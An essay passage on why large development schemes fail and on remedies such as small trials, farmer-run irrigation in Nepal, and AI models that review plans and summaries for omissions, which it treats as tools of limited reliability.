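### Small steps

Scott ends *Seeing Like a State* with four rules of thumb that might make development schemes less prone to disaster:

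- Take a small step, observe the results, and then plan the next one.
- Prefer changes that people can easily undo.
- Allow for surprises, for example by preparing land so that it can grow any of several crops.
- Allow for human inventiveness, on the assumption that people who join a project later will be able to improve its design.

These rules mainly address what is unknown. Scott's model for them is a nutrition leaflet from Yale University's health clinic. It recommended as varied a diet as possible, because researchers were expected to go on discovering essential nutrients and variety protects against deficiencies that nobody can name yet.

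Scott illustrates how much depends on inventiveness with two East German factories from before 1989, where old machines and missing parts constantly threatened the production quota. Each factory relied on one employee who improvised repairs and another who drove around the country trading soap powder, wine and cosmetics for spare parts. Neither role appeared in the official table of organization, so an approver who used that table to cut staff might have dismissed both employees.

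The political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of 'Muddling Through'*, made a related argument about everyday government. To deal with inflation comprehensively, an official would have to rank every value it affects and compare every possible policy, including abolishing all prices. The official can instead pursue one or two goals, compare a few familiar policies and predict their results from those of similar small changes in the past. An official who works this way expects to succeed only partly and to repeat the process endlessly.

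Lindblom accepted that such an official ignores many important consequences. *Assessing incrementalism* explains that he expected other people to raise them, because he thought every important interest has a watchdog. This safeguard fails where a government can silence the watchdog, as Tanzania's did when it banned the Ruvuma Development Association.

Lindblom's steps are small in that each policy differs little from the last, so past experience is a useful guide. A trial can also be small in scale but completely new. A hundred acres of mechanized groundnuts at Kongwa would have followed Scott's advice, although no one could have predicted the result from earlier policies.

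A trial helps only if the damage appears before the planners have to decide. A pilot spruce forest would take about eighty years to produce its first crop. If the second crop then took ten years to fall visibly behind, as the replanted pines did in Louisiana, the warning would come in year 90. Foresters planting 1,000 hectares a year would have planted 90,000 by then, compared with 2,000 if the loss appeared after two years. They could avoid the wait by measuring second crops on land that others planted long before, but the first people to try a method have no such land to study.

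Short trials also miss rare events. If one year in seven was dry at Kongwa, a two-season pilot had a 27 percent chance of including a drought (1 − (6/7)²), and a ten-season pilot had a 79 percent chance. Drought did come in the scheme's second season, but nobody could have counted on that timing. Other problems appear only at full scale. A trial of continuous planting on a single Balinese terrace could have looked excellent, because one farmer would have taken little extra water and bred few extra pests.

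When a trial cannot expose the problem, it matters more whether people can undo the plan. Developers can usually restore yesterday's code, but nobody could bring back the animals that Soviet peasants had slaughtered. Officials sometimes deliberately make a plan harder to undo. In Tanzania, they burned houses partly to stop people from returning.

### Farmers who run their own canals

People who both live with a system and run it can use what they know without having to write it down. Elinor Ostrom's *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital* reports a comparison of 231 irrigation systems in Nepal, 183 managed by farmers and 48 by a government agency. Adequate and predictable water reached the fields at the far end of the canal in 53 percent of the farmers' systems and 11 percent of the agency's, although most of the agency's systems had steel gates and cement-lined canals.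 The farmers also kept their systems in better repair and grew more crops a year on the same land.

Farmers tend to run smaller systems, which might have explained the difference, so the researchers added larger farmer-run systems and smaller agency-run ones. The farmers still did better after adjustments for size and slope. Regmi's *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal* reviews a systematic study by Wai Fung Lam that reached the same conclusion. Lam also found that farmers in farmer-run systems followed the rules more closely than those in agency-run systems and trusted each other nearly twice as much.

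Researchers were surprised to find that irrigation systems with a permanent dam did worse than those with a rough dam of mud and wood that farmers had to keep rebuilding. Ostrom attributes this to an interaction effect. Suppose rebuilding the dam takes 100 people, and only 60 live near the head of the canal. They need 40 people from the tail end, who can refuse to come unless they get water. If a concrete dam needs only 10 people, the farmers at the head can maintain it alone and water their own fields first. An engineer could accurately describe the new dam and the labour it saves but still miss this effect on farmers at the tail end. Lining the canals, by contrast, helped the tail end because less water leaked out along the way.

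The comparison was observational. Ostrom acknowledged that some farmer-run systems had failed totally, and any that disappeared long ago may be missing from the data. In the Chitwan district, Regmi found that systems on gentle east–west rivers had water for more of the year and higher productivity, but farmers on the steep north–south rivers followed their rules more strictly. A good harvest could therefore reflect the river rather than good management. Farmer-run systems serve about two-thirds of Nepal's irrigated land, but ICIMOD's *at the crossroads* reports that they are increasingly under stress, partly because rainfall has become more variable.

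### Participation that outsiders organize

Nepal's farmers had worked out their rules over many years, and a development project cannot easily replace those rules. At Chiregad, an American-funded project built a permanent dam and lined canals in an area that already had five farmer-run systems. The irrigation department appointed a new users' committee that included none of the people who had managed the water. All five villages had received adequate water before the project, but only three received it consistently afterwards.

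Norman Uphoff of Cornell University, who spoke at the same meeting as Ostrom, noted that agencies had often failed to reach or maintain farmers' standards of management even when they copied farmers' structures and incentives, as in the Philippines.

Randomized trials of participation have had mixed results. Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel studied a programme in Sierra Leone that gave villages grants, coached them in making decisions together and required them to include women and young people. A lottery assigned about half of 236 villages to the programme. Their paper, *Reshaping Institutions* (2012), reported better local facilities and some economic gains, but no lasting change in how villages made decisions, how well people worked together or how much say women and young people had.

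In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken compared villager monitoring with government audits in about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. He reported that bringing more villagers into the monitoring had little average effect on how much money went missing. Telling officials that government auditors would certainly check the project reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points.

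The two trials suggest that a seat at a meeting gives people little influence by itself. They don't show that asking people is useless, because neither measured whether villagers' knowledge had improved a plan. But when officials hear a warning and choose to ignore it, the people affected need something they can withhold, as Nepal's tail-end farmers could withhold their labour.

### Looking behind the summary

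An approver who cannot visit the site can still read the material behind the summary, which helps when what the summary omits is recorded elsewhere. In a layered summary, each sentence leads to a fuller page, and each page leads to the evidence. A minister who wondered about the groundnut scheme's "reasonable assumptions" could have traced them to a few years of rainfall figures. With a language model, the minister could have just asked how many years the figures covered.

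Both methods depend on knowing where to look. If one of a plan's 50 sections contains a serious problem and the approver opens five at random, the chance of opening that section is 10 percent. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people have trouble thinking of the right question unprompted. A standard list of questions would help, including who uses the water now and what happens in a dry year.

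The approver could also ask a second reviewer to find the omissions, but telling an AI model to look for them is not enough. In the clinical experiments of Fox and colleagues, a model that checked notes only for accuracy flagged 9.6 percent of the notes with omissions. When the researchers told it to check for completeness too, it flagged 40.3 percent of those notes, but also 31.8 percent of the notes with nothing missing.

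Making the model list the source's facts first worked better. Suppose that 30 of 100 plan summaries have a serious omission, and that the clinical results apply to them:

| Method | Flawed summaries flagged (of 30) | Sound summaries flagged (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the summary is accurate and complete | 12 | 22 |
| List the facts, then check them in separate steps | 7 | 2 |
| List and check the facts in a single prompt | 11 | 4 |

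With the simple request, most of the alarms are false. With the single prompt that lists the facts, the model raises 15 alarms, 11 of them correct, but misses 19 flawed summaries. That prompt worked only when the model had time to reason, so models that reason better may get better results. Human reviewers may not do better. In a separate study of messages to patients, doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions.

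The problem also occurs outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) had already shown that models were poor at noticing deletions from poems, number sequences and code changes, even when they were also given the original. It also warned that a model that learned to spot such deletions might still miss an omitted reasoning step.

A list of facts can include only what the source document contains. An approver could use it to discover that a summary had dropped the governor's advice about Kongwa, but not that the full plan had never considered the roots. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that a reviewer has to think of what the author did not to find such a gap. The models they tested caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

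The same models did far better when they could write a rule for what belonged on the list, such as "words with a double letter", and have a computer apply it. With time to reason, GPT-5.1 could list the items almost as well as it could judge them one by one, as long as such a rule existed. A rule can also answer some questions about a plan. For example, a computer with a complete register can find every well within five kilometres of a new pump, but no rule identifies everything that might go wrong.

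Where a good register exists, an AI reviewer may add little. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested two small models as reviewers of answers that might rely on rules no longer in force. The models did no better overall than a simple lookup in the register, even after the researchers removed half of the register's links.

### AI critics of long documents

Scientific papers are more like plans than clinical notes are, because a reviewer has to judge an argument as well as check facts. AI critics have been useful to paper reviewers. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) cites a large randomized study at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, in which AI feedback led reviewers to revise their reports and engage more with authors' replies.

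In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, since surpassed by newer ones, raised some important problems that every human reviewer had missed. One scientist rated an AI review above all the human ones, but thought the human reviewers had made points that "can only come from years of experience". That kind of knowledge is close to what Scott means by metis. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found a similar division, in which AI listed concrete technical faults and people raised more of the high-level concerns.

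*More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* reports that AI reviewers tend to raise the same points and make too much of minor ones. Three independent reviewers who each catch 30 percent of the problems would together catch about 66 percent (1 − 0.7³), but if all three catch the same problems, the total stays at 30 percent. An approver may therefore find more problems by consulting one local farmer than by adding a third AI model.

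Somebody must also decide which criticisms are right. In a few cases, the scientists accepted an AI criticism as reasonable while admitting they were not experts in the method. A minister would often be in the same position, and would need the reviewer to give evidence for each objection.

### Describing a place in words

A reviewer cannot recover from documents what nobody has written down. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models to capture some of it. Official statistics standardize people's answers, while anthropologists write "thick descriptions", which explain what an action means to the people involved. In the Trobriand Islands, for example, people crossed dangerous waters in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that they never wore. The objects symbolized achievement and social standing, but a table of goods would leave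 that out and make the voyages look pointless.

Thick description used to require trained people, so governments could not use it for whole populations. Kommers and colleagues suggest that a model could devise categories suited to each set of texts and apply them, while human specialists check a sample. For social media posts, the categories might include signs of distress, scored from 0 to 3.

This proposal is untested, and its most concrete version turns words back into numbers. An approver learns little more from an average distress score of 1.4 than from an ordinary statistic, unless the accounts behind the score are included. The method could help capture unwritten knowledge if it starts from what residents say, such as why neighbours in Bali leave their fields dry at the same time.

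Having a model play the residents is cheaper. In *Intelli-Planner* (2026), GPT-3.5 played people affected by a city plan and rated their satisfaction with it. Its ratings exactly matched the judgements of ordinary residents in 86 percent of 50 samples. That may be good enough for common preferences, but a model playing a farmer at Kongwa could bring up the droughts only if somebody had written about them. Costa was also relying on imagined residents when he put the shop windows on the wrong side.

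Many real residents already write to their governments. Specialists in US environmental reviews are developing AI tools to process public comments, which are increasing partly because the public uses AI too. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) warns that people may lose trust or stop taking part if such tools misconstrue or ignore their concerns.

### Making officials explain what they ignored

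Even an accurate account of people's concerns does no good if officials disregard it. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that courts, Congress and the public use AI to search the records behind officials' decisions and identify the assumptions on which each decision depends, so that the decisions are easier to question. These records can be very long. One recent revision of a US air-quality standard changed a single number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation that few outsiders could master.

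Caputo uses the term "scrutability" for the quality that lets outsiders understand the government, and describes it as roughly the inverse of legibility, which lets the government understand them. Under Caputo's proposal, agencies that use AI would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests and versions, and courts would give more weight to an agency's decisions if it had audited its systems properly.

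This remedy suits cases where planners were given the relevant knowledge and ignored it. A similar record for the groundnut scheme could have shown that the mission received the governor's advice about Kongwa and overrode it, and Parliament could have asked why. But the remedy works only if somebody has the power to act on the answer. Stalin received written warnings about hunger and replied to one in writing, but no court could have overruled him.

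### Who holds the description?

Information that helps an approver understand a community can also help someone exploit it, an objection Kommers and colleagues raise to their own proposal. A state that analyses for a good purpose what everyone writes can also use the analysis to find dissenters, without the spies and informants George Orwell imagined in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

The danger is greatest where people survive by hiding things. Russian peasants had long concealed land from officials, and in a bad year the grain from a hidden field could keep a family alive. A system that gave a sympathetic planner a full account of the village would have given the same account to the grain collectors. Kommers and colleagues answer a related political objection by saying that good political solutions need the technology first, but this does little for people whose government already wants their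 grain.

Communities could instead control the information themselves. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies to AI the principles Ostrom found in long-lasting shared resources such as irrigation systems. Examples include data trusts, whose trustees must act in the interests of the people the data describe, and the CARE principles, which assert Indigenous communities' collective control over their data. Under such an arrangement, a village could tell an approver that a site has no water in the dry season without revealing how much grain each household has stored.

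One of Ostrom's principles is that outside authorities must not challenge people's right to organize. The Ruvuma villages lost that right when the government banned their association, and a data trust under the same government would probably have lasted no longer.
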